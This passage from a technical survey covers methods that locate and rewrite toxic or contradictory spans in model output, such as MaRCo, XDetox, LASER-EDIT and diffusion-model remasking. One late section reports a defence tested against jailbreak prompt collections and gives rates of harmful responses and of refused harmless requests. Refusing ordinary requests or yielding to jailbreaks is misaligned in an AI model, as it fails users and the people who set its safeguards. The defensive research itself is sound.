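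### How many tokens to put back

BERT predicts one token for each mask, so with a single mask it can write "risky" but not "a bit risky". A simple rule is to use as many masks as deleted tokens, but polite wording often differs in length from the rude wording it replaces.

Son and colleagues put three masks in every gap and accept a replacement of zero to three tokens. They chose three because the human-marked spans in their test data averaged about three tokens. However, the longest toxic span was 10 tokens and the longest contradictory span was 17. Replacing a 17-token span with three tokens will almost certainly lose some of the meaning.

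In MaRCo, Hallinan and colleagues use BART, a model that reads a damaged text and writes a repaired version. BART can replace one mask with several tokens or none, so they don't have to choose the replacement's length in advance.

An empty replacement is often the best edit when the unwanted word is optional. "Your idiotic plan" becomes "your plan" and loses only the insult. But deleting "idiotic" from the refund sentence leaves the ungrammatical "Your plan was, but you can still get a refund". One of the test sentences for MaRCo was a complaint about "so many black people around", and MaRCo dropped "black". CondBERT can't leave a gap empty, as Son and colleagues point out, so it wrote "so many other nice people around".

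### Whether the editor can read the original words

The pipeline can hide the deleted words from the editor or leave them in its input. If the input includes "idiotic", the editor is likely to output it again or choose a close synonym. If the word is hidden, the editor has to infer what the draft meant from the remaining text. Losing the original word matters most when the locator marked it by mistake.

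Son and colleagues hide the deleted words from their masked language model, so it can restore "was" from the context but has to guess at "30". *Text Detoxification using Large Pre-trained Neural Models* (Dale, Voronov and colleagues, 2021) presents CondBERT, which leaves the original word in place while BERT predicts a substitute. MaRCo gives the original sentence to one model and the masked sentence to two others.

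### CondBERT and fixed scores for each word

CondBERT, MaRCo and XDetox are mainly of historical interest now. Their editors have between 110 and 139 million parameters, tiny by current standards, so their scores are a poor guide to what a good editor could achieve today. But each handles toxic fillings differently, and later systems still use their methods and make the same mistakes.

CondBERT starts with a classifier that ignores word order and gives every word a fixed toxicity score. It marks the words that score above a threshold adjusted for each sentence. For each marked word, BERT then generates substitutes of one or more tokens. CondBERT lowers the probability of each substitute according to its toxicity score. To preserve the meaning, it also ranks substitutes higher if their embeddings are similar to the original word's.

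Suppose BERT gives "stupid" a probability of 0.40, "risky" 0.10 and "great" 0.08. If the toxicity penalty divides the probability of "stupid" by 100, it falls to 0.004 and "risky" becomes the most probable word. Comparing embeddings should then favor "risky" over "great", but it may not, because words with opposite meanings occur in similar sentences ("the plan was good", "the plan was bad") and so often have similar embeddings. In an example from Lee and colleagues, CondBERT turned an insult aimed at people in the music industry into praise for "the biggest and most famous musical duos".

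Fixed scores also miss anything that depends on context. "Joke" is a harmless word, so its score would not lead CondBERT to reject "Your plan was a joke". In the MaRCo experiments, one test sentence said that nobody has "time to pick all that cotton", a racist reference to slavery. CondBERT returned it unchanged because no word in it is offensive by itself.

CondBERT's rewrites tend to be clumsy, though it is hard to say how clumsy. *LLM in the Loop* (2025), which presents a dataset of 8,276 hateful texts with harmless rewrites, gives CondBERT 0.95 for removing the hateful style but only 0.05 for fluency. ParaGeDi, a system by Dale and colleagues that paraphrases the whole sentence, scored the same on style and 0.62 on fluency. Lee and colleagues measured a fluency of 0.75 for CondBERT on a different set of comments. CondBERT's two fluency scores probably differ so much because of how each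 team ran and scored the system, as well as the texts they used, so we shouldn't rely much on the 0.05.

### MaRCo and the clean word that reverses the meaning

MaRCo replaces the fixed scores with language models, which can take context into account. Hallinan and colleagues used three copies of BART. They left the base copy unchanged, trained a second on a million news comments that no annotator had called toxic, and trained the third on 100,000 comments that more than half of the annotators had called toxic.

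At each position, each model gives every possible next token a logit, a raw score that can be any number. MaRCo combines the three scores:

$$P(X_i) = \text{softmax}(z_i + \alpha_1 z_i^+ - \alpha_2 z_i^-)$$

Here *z* is the logit from the base model, *z⁺* the logit from the clean-text model and *z⁻* the logit from the toxic-text model. The two weights α set how strongly the clean-text and toxic-text models influence the result. The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each total and rescales the results so they add up to one.

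The base model takes the original sentence as input, while the other two take the masked one. The base model mostly copies its input, and the other two push it away from the original where toxic and clean writers would choose different words. Suppose MaRCo mistakenly masks "30", the number of days allowed for a refund. Toxic and clean writers would use about the same number there, so the effects of the other two models largely cancel out, and the base model puts "30" back.

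The next table applies the formula to the gap in "Your plan was ___", with invented logits, both weights set to 1, and only three possible words.

| Word | Base | Clean | Toxic | Total | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "idiotic" | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0.02 |
| "risky" | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.37 |
| "great" | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.61 |

The base model alone would have chosen "idiotic". The other two models lower that word's total from 4 to 1, as intended. But they also raise "great" above "risky", because "great" is more common in clean comments than in toxic ones. The customer now reads, "Your plan was great, but you can still get a refund within 30 days." This removes the insult but praises a plan that the chatbot was criticising. The formula doesn't measure whether the new word means the same as the old one. Only the base model's tendency to copy the original word protects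 the meaning, and that tendency also favours the insult.

The weights in the experiments were larger than 1, which makes this worse. Hallinan and colleagues list 1.5 for the clean-text model and 4.25 to 5 for the toxic-text model, depending on the dataset. Lee and colleagues, who reused the released models, list the same numbers the other way round. Lee and colleagues' version seems more likely to be right, because all three models assign high probability to the existing word outside the gaps, and a weight of 4.25 on the toxic-text model would outweigh the other two and stop MaRCo from copying that word.

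Swapping the weights of 1.5 and 4.75 makes no difference to the choice between "great" and "risky". In either order, the lead of "great" grows from 0.5 to 2.625, so it becomes about 14 times as likely as "risky".

Hallinan and colleagues tested MaRCo on three collections that contain little of the open abuse found in MaRCo's training data. One came from a blog where people post offensive remarks they have heard, and another from a Reddit forum on the same subject. The third, DynaHate, contains hate speech that people wrote to fool a classifier. On the 298 remarks in the blog's test set, MaRCo reduced the average toxicity score from 0.272 to 0.141, while CondBERT reduced it to 0.148 and ParaGeDi to 0.172.

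People saw a larger difference. The researchers showed three workers each pair of rewrites, for 75 sentences from each validation and test set, and asked which was less toxic. The workers chose MaRCo 2.2 times as often as CondBERT and 1.9 times as often as ParaGeDi when comparing it with each. This is good evidence that MaRCo removes subtle toxicity better than a word list. But the workers were comparing toxicity, so they could still choose a rewrite that reversed the meaning, and would probably choose "great" over "risky".

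The same workers flagged 9.3% of MaRCo's rewrites and 9.7% of CondBERT's as ungrammatical. MaRCo had looked far more fluent by perplexity, with 39 on the blog remarks against CondBERT's 89. Perplexity measured with one language model seems to exaggerate differences in fluency that readers hardly notice.

### XDetox and choosing the least toxic version

XDetox fills gaps the same way as MaRCo but chooses the masks with its own locator, which scores each token's contribution to toxicity. It then samples three rewrites of the sentence, adds up the token scores in each and keeps the one with the lowest total.

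Most of the improvement came from the masks. On the openly toxic comments, they lowered the average toxicity score to 0.200, and choosing among three versions lowered it only slightly further, to 0.189. Choosing among versions had a similarly small effect on the other datasets.

That last step can also damage the meaning. In the example with MaRCo's logits, one draw gives "great" 61% of the time. The classifier probably finds "great" the least toxic of the three words. If so, XDetox writes "great" whenever it appears in at least one of the three draws, which happens 94% of the time (1 − 0.39³). Sampling more versions makes the program more likely to pick the blandest word that the models can produce.

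In one published example, XDetox changed a hateful sentence claiming that a country "is ruined all because of diversity" to "this country is great all because of diversity and inclusion". A chatbot that turns criticism into praise gives its users wrong information, even if few people would object to reversing this sentence. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their system sometimes loses the original meaning.

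In head-to-head comparisons, people preferred XDetox to each of the three older systems on every dataset, for both fluency and low toxicity. The margins were usually less than 10 percentage points.

The same tests weaken the case for MaRCo. On the openly toxic comments, CondBERT reached an average toxicity of 0.199, far better than MaRCo's 0.294 and almost as good as XDetox. In their own comparison, Bhan and colleagues also found CondBERT's rewrites less toxic on average than MaRCo's. So MaRCo's advantage probably applies mainly to subtle toxicity, since a list of bad words works well when the toxicity comes from the words themselves.

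Bhan and colleagues also found that CondBERT produced the least plausible text of all the systems, while MaRCo and ParaGeDi made the text more plausible than the original. They attribute their own system's low plausibility partly to the small size of its gap-filling model, which has 66 million parameters. Size probably doesn't explain CondBERT's result, because its editor has 110 million parameters, not much smaller than MaRCo's copies of BART, which have 139 million each. A more likely reason is that CondBERT has to fit its substitutes into a sentence it can't otherwise change, while BART writes the whole sentence from left to right and can adjust the words around a replacement.

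### Scoring whole sentences with energy models

LASER-EDIT has two editors. One is a large language model that follows instructions, and the other is a direct successor to CondBERT that combines a masked language model with energy models. In most of Son and colleagues' tests, the energy-guided editor satisfied the constraints more reliably than the large language model, but it was slower and its output was less fluent.

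It improves on CondBERT by scoring each candidate as part of the sentence. An energy model that reads "Your plan was a joke" can recognise the insult although every word in it is harmless. The program adds the energy for each constraint to an energy for fluency:

$$E(y) = w_f E_f(y) + \sum_c w_c E_c(y)$$

The fluency energy *E_f* is the negative logarithm of the probability that a left-to-right language model assigns to the text. Son and colleagues use Qwen2.5-7B as this model. For toxicity and contradictions, the constraint energy *E_c* is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability that the text is acceptable. For toxicity, the weights *w* are 1 for fluency and 10 for the constraint.

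An operator can add a constraint by adding a term to the model's energy score. This works because energy models are unnormalised, so their scores don't have to add up to one as probabilities do (Ou, 2022, *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing*). But the scores have no common scale. For two kinds of consistency check, Son and colleagues used constraint weights of 100,000 and 0.000002. They found these weights by trying many settings and measuring how often the edits met the constraint and how grammatical they were, so a new constraint needs test data before anyone can use it.

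The next table gives invented energies for four ways of filling the gap in the refund sentence, with the weights for toxicity.

| Filling | Fluency energy | Probability of being acceptable | Constraint energy | Combined energy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "stupid" | 29 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 59.0 |
| "risky" | 31 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 31.3 |
| "great" | 33 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 33.1 |
| nothing | 38 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 38.2 |

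"Stupid" is the most fluent filling, but its constraint energy puts it last in the ranking by combined energy. That ranking only guides the search. To choose the final text, the program discards every text whose constraint energy is above a threshold and takes the most fluent of the rest. The toxicity threshold is −log 0.95, or about 0.05, so "risky", "great" and the empty filling all pass, and the program chooses "risky", the most fluent of the three.

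This rule avoids the mistake in XDetox. "Great" is slightly cleaner than "risky", but once both have passed the threshold, being cleaner earns nothing.

### Searching for a replacement

The search begins by putting three masks in the first gap. RoBERTa, a masked language model similar to BERT, uses the text on both sides to predict the 10 most likely tokens for each mask. These give 1,000 (10 × 10 × 10) possible three-token replacements, and scoring them all with two neural networks would take too long.

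The program uses beam search instead, which extends only the best few candidates at each step. It goes through the following steps:

1. It scores the 10 candidates for the first mask and keeps the best five.
2. It extends each of those five with the 10 candidates for the second mask, scores the 50 results and keeps five.
3. It does the same for the third mask, which takes another 50 evaluations.

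This takes 110 evaluations instead of 1,000. Ordinary beam search would keep only the five longest candidates at the end. This version also keeps the five best candidates of each shorter length and the empty replacement, for a total of 16 candidates with zero to three tokens each.

The program then rescores these 16 candidates, and for some tasks it includes the text after the gap. Scores during the search cover only the text through the end of the replacement. "Your plan was a" is a good beginning, so the search may keep "a" as a one-token candidate. Adding the rest of the sentence gives "Your plan was a, but you can still get a refund", and the fluency energy rises sharply. This is also the first stage at which the word "but" counts against "great".

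If the draft has a second gap, the program keeps the best five versions and repeats the search for each, which takes up to 550 more evaluations. Two gaps take about 660 evaluations, plus the rescoring, while trying every pair of three-token replacements would take a million. After the last gap, the program chooses the final version by threshold and fluency. The search uses no random sampling, so the same draft always gets the same edit, which makes the system easier to audit.

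The algorithm can miss a good one-token replacement because RoBERTa fills a gap of three tokens, and a one-token replacement has to come from its proposals for the first mask. If RoBERTa predicts something like "a bit risky", its top 10 proposals for that mask may be words such as "a", "very" and "too". If "risky" isn't among them, the program can't use it as the whole replacement.

The fluency energy also favours short replacements. It sums a non-negative amount for each token, so an extra token raises the total unless it makes the following text more predictable. This probably does little harm with insults, where a shorter replacement is often better. It could be a problem when the replacement has to convey information, as in a corrected statement about the shop's refund policy.

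### What the energy leaves out

Like MaRCo's formula, the combined energy has no term that compares the edit with the draft. In the example, "risky" scores better than "great" because the draft continues with "but". If it had continued with "and you can still get a refund", "great" might have been more fluent, in which case the program would have chosen it.

One of Son and colleagues' examples has this fault. The draft described the Darwin Awards, a joke prize for people who die through their own foolishness, and included the phrase "acts of such sheer idiocy". The energy-guided editor changed this to "acts of such selflessness". The toxicity score of the whole passage fell from 0.62 to 0.16, and the sentence is grammatical, but it now means that the winners died nobly.

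An older method, Mix and Match, includes a safeguard against this. As Ou describes it, a masked language model proposes a change to one token, and an energy score determines whether the change is accepted. When Mix and Match revises an existing text, it adds a term to the energy that rewards similarity to the original. On the Darwin Awards passage it produced "catastrophic idiocy", which keeps the meaning but leaves the toxicity score at 0.38. It also considers every token for replacement, so it can change unmarked words, and it is much slower. An operator could add a similarity term to the energy in LASER-EDIT without adopting these drawbacks, but would need to set its weight carefully, because too high a weight would favor keeping the insult.

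### Smoothing the result

The energy-guided editor sometimes produces broken sentences. In the Darwin Awards passage, it also changed "This prestigious (although macabre) award" to "A Darwin prestigious (although macabre) award". Son and colleagues therefore offer an optional last step that uses a large language model to correct the edited text's grammar and flow. In the prompt, they instruct the model not to add or remove information or change the tone.

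Smoothing repaired "A Darwin prestigious" but kept "selflessness", because the model was instructed to preserve the meaning of the edited text, which was already wrong. A smoothing model that also received the draft could compare the two texts, but it might then restore the insult.

Smoothing improved fluency only slightly. In the toxicity test, it lowered the perplexity of the edited texts from 6.49 to 6.36, compared with 5.24 for the original drafts. Smoothing can also undo part of the edit. Among the edited sets of questions and answers about pictures, 97% were consistent before smoothing and 93% afterwards. The algorithm applies its threshold before smoothing, so an operator who uses smoothing should run the checker again on the smoothed text.

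## Refilling the span with a large language model

A large language model can also act as the editor. Unlike RoBERTa, it can follow an instruction such as "keep the tone polite", and the operator doesn't have to set the number of tokens in each gap in advance. But it may also change parts of the draft that the locator didn't mark. How much it changes depends on what text the operator gives it and what it is asked to return.

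### Four ways to ask for an edit

The operator can ask the model to fill the gaps. The editor receives "Your plan was ___, but you can still get a refund within 30 days", along with the customer's message and an instruction to be polite. Son and colleagues use this kind of prompt to remove toxicity in LASER-EDIT. The editor may still fill the gap with the hidden insult. In the Darwin Awards passage, the locator marked "stupid" and the program hid it, but the editor wrote "stupid" again, probably because the passage goes on to mention a "lack of common sense". It did better with "sheer idiocy", which it replaced with "extraordinary folly", while the energy-guided editor wrote "selflessness".

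The pipeline can also send the complete draft with a list of the bad spans, in this case "idiotic". Seeing the word helps the editor keep the meaning but makes a close synonym such as "foolish" more likely. The editor may also leave an insult that the locator missed, since the list suggests that the other words are fine. For contradictions, Son and colleagues send both the original sentence and a copy with gaps.

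The operator can also ask for a rewrite without saying where the problem is. This suits insults that don't depend on a single word, such as "Your plan was about what I'd expect from you". But the model has to find the problem itself, and it can change any part of the text. Such a rewrite of the Darwin Awards passage kept both "stupid" and "sheer idiocy" while rephrasing several harmless parts, and the toxicity score fell only from 0.62 to 0.51.

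Finally, developers train some models to write the missing middle of a text, mostly for completing computer code. They cut a training document in two places, move the middle piece to the end, and put special markers between the pieces. The model reads the beginning and the ending, then writes the middle from left to right until it produces an end marker. For the refund sentence, it would read "Your plan was" and ", but you can still get a refund within 30 days." Models trained only this way don't reliably follow instructions, so the operator may have to generate several middles and let the checker choose one.

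| Request | What stays fixed | What can change unnoticed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fill the gaps | Everything outside the gaps, if a program inserts the fillings | The meaning of the deleted words |
| Fix the listed spans | Nothing for certain | Unlisted words, especially near the spans |
| Rewrite without locations | Nothing for certain | Facts, length and tone anywhere in the draft |
| Write the middle | The beginning and the ending | The meaning of the deleted words |

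The first row depends on how the pipeline assembles the final text. If the editor returns only "risky" and a program inserts it, the 30 days can't change. If the editor returns the complete response, only the instructions protect the rest. Son and colleagues' editor returned complete texts, and in the Darwin Awards passage it rephrased unmarked sentences. It even changed the user's opening words, which it had instructions to leave alone, from "sacrifice their own life" to "sacrificially end their own life". A program can catch this by comparing the edit with the draft word by word and rejecting any change outside the marked spans.

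### Whether locations help

Son and colleagues tested how much it helps an editor to know where the unwanted content is. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, rewrote drafts when given no locations, locations it had found in an earlier prompt, or locations from an energy model. The researchers also tested the energy-guided editor from the previous section.

GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the drafts for the toxicity and contradiction tests. For toxicity, it continued each of 250 harmless openings 10 times, and the researchers kept the 332 continuations that the energy model rated less than 95% likely to be acceptable. For contradictions, it wrote 10 statements about each of 1,000 short texts, and they kept the 3,105 statements that scored below 99%. A third test used 300 contradictory sets of questions and answers about pictures, and a fourth used 300 contradictory sets of sentences. The table shows the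 share of edited texts that satisfied the constraint, according to Perspective API for toxicity, three outside classifiers for contradictions and GPT-5 mini for the sets.

| Test | No locations | Editor's own locations | Energy model's locations | Energy-guided editor with smoothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxicity | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Contradictions | 94% | 92% | 90% | 95% |
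| Questions and answers | 33% | 36% | 45% | 93% |
| Sets of sentences | about 10% | 17% | 21% | 42% |

The toxicity test was too easy to separate the methods by success rate, but using the energy model's locations gave a lower average toxicity score than the other two ways of using Qwen. Locations clearly improved the results for the two kinds of sets but worsened them for contradictions.

One likely reason is how much text the editor has to search. Each statement in the contradiction test is a single sentence, so the editor can find the problem easily, and a poorly placed gap only hinders it. A set of answers is harder to search. In one example, eight answers were consistent with each other, and three implied that there was a woman on the sidewalk. The ninth answered "no" when asked whether there was a woman. When the editor was given locations, it changed only the ninth answer. Without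 them, it changed the other three, and even answered "no" when asked where the woman was. The judge accepted both versions as consistent.

Giving the editor the error locations did help with some contradictions. In one example, the source text said that Egypt had submitted the film *Destiny* for an Academy Award but that it was not nominated. GPT-3.5 Turbo's draft said it was nominated. The plain rewrite changed this to "was nominated but did not win", which is still wrong. With locations, the editor correctly wrote "was not nominated" but dropped the film's title.

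The contradiction percentages probably overstate how much the editors repaired, because many consistent drafts also fell below the 99% threshold and were edited. Son and colleagues repeated the test with drafts from three other models, and the outside classifiers found contradictions in only 5% to 13% of the drafts below the threshold. For Llama 3.1, editing with locations lowered the rate from 13% to 9%, and energy-guided editing lowered it to 3%. If GPT-3.5 Turbo's drafts were similar, about nine in ten were already consistent, so 90% consistency after editing would be no improvement.

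More accurate locations would hardly have helped with the question-and-answer sets. When Son and colleagues gave Qwen the correct locations, it repaired only 48% of the sets, compared with 45% using the energy model's locations. The main limit was Qwen's ability to work out a consistent answer. The energy-guided editor did much better, but it had up to eight rounds of editing for each set, while Qwen had one.

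A stronger editor would probably repair more sets, but it might still benefit from locations. In one published example, GPT-5.4 had to correct a set with two wrong answers. It corrected one when it had no locations and did not reason first, and both when it was given the locations.

Giving Qwen the locations didn't guarantee that it would preserve the rest of the text, either. Son and colleagues measured preservation with BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of the words in two texts and gives identical texts a score of 1. On toxicity, Qwen scored 0.78 with the energy model's locations, slightly below the energy-guided editor with smoothing, which scored 0.81. This is consistent with the changes to unmarked text in the Darwin Awards passage. On contradictions, Qwen preserved more than the editor, scoring 0.87 compared with 0.72.

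### Two constraints at once

An edit that fixes one problem can leave another. Son and colleagues took 500 pairs of contradictory statements and had Qwen3-8B write two toxic versions of the second statement in each pair. They kept the 561 versions that outside classifiers labelled both toxic and contradictory, and the editors had to fix both problems.

| Method | Both fixed | Only toxicity fixed |
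| --- | --- | --- |
| Energy-guided editor | 86.76% | 10.55% |
| Qwen searches once for each problem, then edits | 79.96% | 19.68% |
| Energy models supply the locations, Qwen edits | 69.95% | 29.87% |
| Qwen rewrites without locations | 66.73% | 32.38% |
| Qwen searches for both problems together, then edits | 61.72% | 38.10% |

Nearly all the failures were polite statements that still contradicted the other statement in the pair. Rewording is usually enough to remove an insult, but removing a contradiction requires comparing the two statements.

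Searching for both problems in one prompt was worse than not searching at all. Searching for each problem in a separate prompt and combining the results did 18 percentage points better and also beat the energy models' locations. An operator who has several rules and no trained energy models is therefore better off giving each rule its own search.

Most of the energy-guided editor's 20-point lead over plain rewriting came from using the energy models to choose the replacement, so the lead is weak evidence that locations alone help. Giving Qwen the same kind of locations improved on plain rewriting by only three points, or 18 statements out of 561, which could be chance.

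The energy-guided editor also had two advantages that may not carry over to other text. Its energy model for contradictions was trained on the same three public collections of sentence pairs as at least one of the judging classifiers, and two of those collections supplied the pairs for this test. The editor's outputs were also the least similar to the originals, with a BERTScore of 0.39, compared with 0.45 for plain rewriting.

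### Naming the toxic words in 15 languages

An operator without an energy model can use a word list to locate the spans. In *Leveraging Comparable Toxicity Lexicons in Prompt Instructions for Multilingual Text Detoxification*, El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026) tested this on 600 toxic comments in each of 15 languages. In one prompt, they told the model to detoxify the sentence. In the other, they listed the toxic words a program had found in it and told the model to remove them but keep the meaning and style similar. Both prompts were in the language of the comment.

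| Model and prompt | Non-toxicity | Similarity to the original | Overlap with a human rewrite | Joint score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, no list | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, with list | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, no list | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, with list | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.41 |

The list improved every score for GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4.1 mini preserved more of the comments, but its outputs became more toxic. It may have removed the words on the list and left others that weren't on it.

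The joint score hides this loss. It multiplies the other three scores for each comment and averages the results, so two gains in faithfulness can outweigh a drop in non-toxicity. That trade-off may be reasonable when suggesting a rewrite to the comment's author, but an operator who needs to keep insults out of a chatbot's answers should look at the non-toxicity score separately.

Only the prompt with the list mentioned keeping the meaning and style, so some of the gain in similarity may come from that instruction. But the list itself probably matters in languages where the model knows fewer swear words. For GPT-4.1 mini, the joint score rose from 0.25 to 0.48 in Arabic and from 0.35 to 0.55 in German, but only from 0.52 to 0.53 in English.

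Training can reduce the trade-off. El Attar and colleagues also trained two multilingual models, mT5 and Aya-101, on pairs of toxic and rewritten comments, with and without the lists. The models trained with the lists scored higher on both non-toxicity and similarity. In the best model, a version of Aya-101, non-toxicity rose from 0.66 to 0.71 and similarity from 0.89 to 0.91.

### Models that write by filling masks

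Unlike the large models described so far, which write from left to right, a masked diffusion language model begins with a response made entirely of masks and predicts all the hidden tokens at once. It keeps the predictions it is most confident in, leaves the rest masked, and repeats with more of the text in place. Because the model has learned to fill masks anywhere, a program can mask a finished token again and have the model refill it.

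In practice, most of these models divide the response into blocks and finish one block before starting the next. LLaDA2.1, a recent model of this type, normally uses blocks of 32 tokens. It can fill a block in any order, but it can't change earlier blocks. Once it reached the last sentence of a long answer, it therefore couldn't change an insult in the first sentence unless a program reopened that block.

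Filling several masks in one step is fast, but tokens filled in the same step can't take account of each other. Suppose "Your plan was ___ ___" should end with "quite risky" half the time and "a mistake" the other half. A model that fills both gaps at once chooses "quite" or "a" for the first and, independently, "risky" or "mistake" for the second. Half its sentences end with "quite mistake" or "a risky". Zhong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, give the smallest possible error from this independence:

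$$C(Y \mid X) = \sum_i H(y_i \mid X) - H(Y \mid X)$$

Here *X* is the context, *Y* is the group of tokens filled together, and *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In the example, each word alone has an entropy of 0.69, and so does the pair, because the first word determines the second. The error is 0.69 + 0.69 − 0.69, or 0.69. This error is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure from the first section.

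Zhong and colleagues tested eight masked diffusion models on 58 benchmarks and found that they still trailed ordinary models of similar size. The ones that came closest usually generated text in small blocks. One used blocks of four tokens and filled one token per step, which loses most of the speed of parallel generation. On mathematics, reasoning and code, the diffusion models wrote largely from left to right, even though they could use any order. Zhong and colleagues argue that generating text in parallel and then editing it could repair some of the errors while keeping much of the speed.

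### Replacing a token or masking it again

LLaDA2.1 already edits its own text through token-to-token editing. At each step, the program checks every finished token in the current block and replaces it if the model gives a different token a probability above 0.5. Yao (2026) points out in *Targeted Remasking* that this rule can leave an obvious mistake in place. In "He felt very purple", LLaDA2.1 gives "purple" a probability of only 0.00002, but it gives "sad" only 0.12 and "happy" 0.11. No replacement passes 0.5, so "purple" stays.

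Yao proposes token-to-mask remasking, which separates finding the mistake from choosing its replacement. In the version used for the main tests, the program masks a finished token again if its own probability falls below 0.3:

$$x_i \leftarrow \text{mask} \quad \text{if} \quad p(x_i \mid \text{rest of the text}) < 0.3$$

The model fills the new mask at a later step, when more of the surrounding text may be in place. To prevent endless changes, the program re-masks each position at most once, and at each step it re-masks no more than a quarter of the finished tokens it can edit.

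A mask also distorts nearby predictions less than a wrong word does. Yao tested this with the sentence "I went to ___ and visited the ___ Tower", putting different words in the first gap and having the model predict the second. The model gave "Eiffel" a probability of 0.97 when the first gap held "France", 0.82 when it held a mask, and 0.33 when it held an unrelated word, "banana". With "Japan", it predicted "Tokyo" with a probability of 0.91. If "Japan" is a mistake, leaving it in place therefore produces a second mistake, which masking it usually avoids.

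On CMATH, a set of 1,098 Chinese primary-school mathematics problems, accuracy was 82.33% with token-to-token editing and 88.25% with remasking. Token-to-token editing got 194 problems wrong. In 155 of these, the reasoning contained the right answer but the final answer was corrupt, for example 188 instead of 18. Remasking fixed 92 of the 155. In all, it corrected 104 problems and got 39 wrong that token-to-token editing had got right.

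The gain seems specific to this kind of error. Scores on nine of the other 11 benchmarks, including two in mathematics, changed by less than half a percentage point. Instruction following improved by about one point, and the score on a set of 164 programming problems fell from 64% to 61%, a difference of about five problems. Yao chose the settings using 100 of the CMATH test problems, which may have inflated the result slightly. However, every setting tried on those problems beat token-to-token editing.

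Neither method would remove the insult from the refund sentence. Both look for tokens with a low probability under the model, and "idiotic" had a probability of 0.83 in the first section's example. To remove unwanted content, the program has to use a classifier that recognises that content to choose what to mask.

### Remasking unsafe text

In *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models*, Lee, Han and Kim (2026) combine remasking with such a classifier. They first checked whether diffusion models correct harmful text on their own. In LLaDA responses that turned out harmful, 80% of the finished tokens with high harmfulness scores still had high scores 32 steps later, and 72% did after 96 steps.

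Their defence has two parts. The first is steering, which changes the model's internal representations while it writes. Before deployment, the researchers compare the representations of harmful and harmless requests, which gives a direction for measuring risk. They also compare safe refusals with unsafe answers, which gives a direction for moving the text towards safety. At each step *t*, the program computes a risk score *s* and turns it into a strength between 0 and 1:

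$$g_t = \text{clip}\left(\frac{s_t - \tau}{\delta},\, 0,\, 1\right)$$

"Clip" means that results below 0 become 0 and results above 1 become 1. With a threshold *τ* of 7 and a width *δ* of 2, a risk score of 6 gives no steering, 8 gives half strength, and 9 or more gives full strength. The program steers only positions that are still masked, so it can't alter a finished word.

Remasking lets the model replace words it has already generated. When the model completes its first block of 32 tokens, a small classifier estimates the probability that the response is unsafe. If that probability reaches a threshold, the program masks the whole block again, along with 80% of the tokens in the user's prompt, and the model refills them under steering. Masking the prompt removes much of the context that led to the harmful answer.

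This is closer to regenerating the response than editing it. The refund sentence fits in one block, so the program would erase the 30 days along with the insult and hide most of the customer's question. Lek and colleagues' experiment with unsafe prompts was closer to a draft-and-edit pipeline because LLaDA-Guard masked only the highest-ranked tokens.

Lee, Han and Kim tested the defence on three collections of harmful requests, using several kinds of prompt designed to get past a model's safety training. The table shows the average share of responses that two judging models labelled harmful.

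| Model | Collection | No defence | Steering and remasking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaDA-8B | JailbreakBench | 41.4% | 22.7% |
| LLaDA-8B | HarmBench | 50.4% | 24.9% |
| LLaDA-8B | StrongREJECT | 47.5% | 25.6% |
| Dream-7B | JailbreakBench | 18.5% | 17.3% |
| Dream-7B | HarmBench | 21.3% | 19.3% |
| Dream-7B | StrongREJECT | 21.0% | 18.5% |

The defence roughly halved harmful responses from LLaDA-8B but made little difference to Dream-7B, which was safer to begin with. Adding a safety reminder to the prompt worked better than the defence for Dream-7B on all three collections, but it made LLaDA-8B's average slightly worse.

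Both parts of the defence reduced harmful responses. On the hardest prompts for LLaDA-8B, 63.4% of responses were harmful with the full defence. The share rose to 73.5% without steering and to 82.0% when the program left the user's prompt unmasked.

The effect on ordinary answers varied by task. LLaDA-8B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 82.5% to 73.0%, while its accuracy on the harder MATH-500 hardly changed. False alarms may explain part of the drop, because the program remasks LLaDA-8B's responses when the estimated risk is only 12%, and removing 80% of a response makes it hard for the model to solve a word problem. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 11.5% to 13.8% for LLaDA-8B but fell from 32.9% to 23.7% for Dream-7B. DiffuGuard, an earlier remasking defence, reduced performance far more in the same tests, cutting LLaDA-8B's GSM8K accuracy to 12.7%.

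## Checking the edit, repeating it and stopping

If a text fails the final check, the pipeline can edit it again. Suppose the editor changes the refund sentence to "Your plan was foolish, but you can still get a refund within 30 days." The checker rejects this, so the locator marks "foolish", the editor replaces it with "risky", and the checker accepts the new version.

The operator has to choose the threshold, the maximum number of rounds and what happens when no edit passes. Son and colleagues allow LASER-EDIT up to eight rounds for contradictory sets of sentences but only one for toxicity, and the program returns a text whether or not it passed. Abstaining is safer than returning a text that failed. A chatbot's operator can also have the model write a new draft, or pass the customer to a person.

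### How strict the threshold should be

LASER-EDIT uses a threshold, expressed here as the lowest acceptable probability that a text meets the constraint, to decide both which drafts to edit and which candidate replacement to use. Son and colleagues tested thresholds from 0.39 to 0.99 for toxicity and from 0.48 to 0.99 for contradictions. The lower values were those that best separated acceptable from unacceptable texts in their validation data. With stricter thresholds, more outputs generally satisfied the constraint, but perplexity rose moderately.

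In the main experiments, the toxicity threshold was the 90th percentile of the scores in the validation data, or 0.95, so an edit had to score as less toxic than nine tenths of those texts. The threshold for contradictions was the 75th percentile, or 0.99, which is why the program edited so many drafts that were already consistent.

A strict threshold can also change the meaning. In the earlier example with invented energies, "risky" had a 0.97 probability of being acceptable and "great" had 0.99. The program chose "risky" at a threshold of 0.95. At 0.985 only "great" passes, so the customer reads praise for a bad plan, and at 0.995 nothing passes. The threshold test measured fluency and constraint satisfaction but not content preservation, so it could not have detected such a change in meaning.

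### Accepting only edits that help

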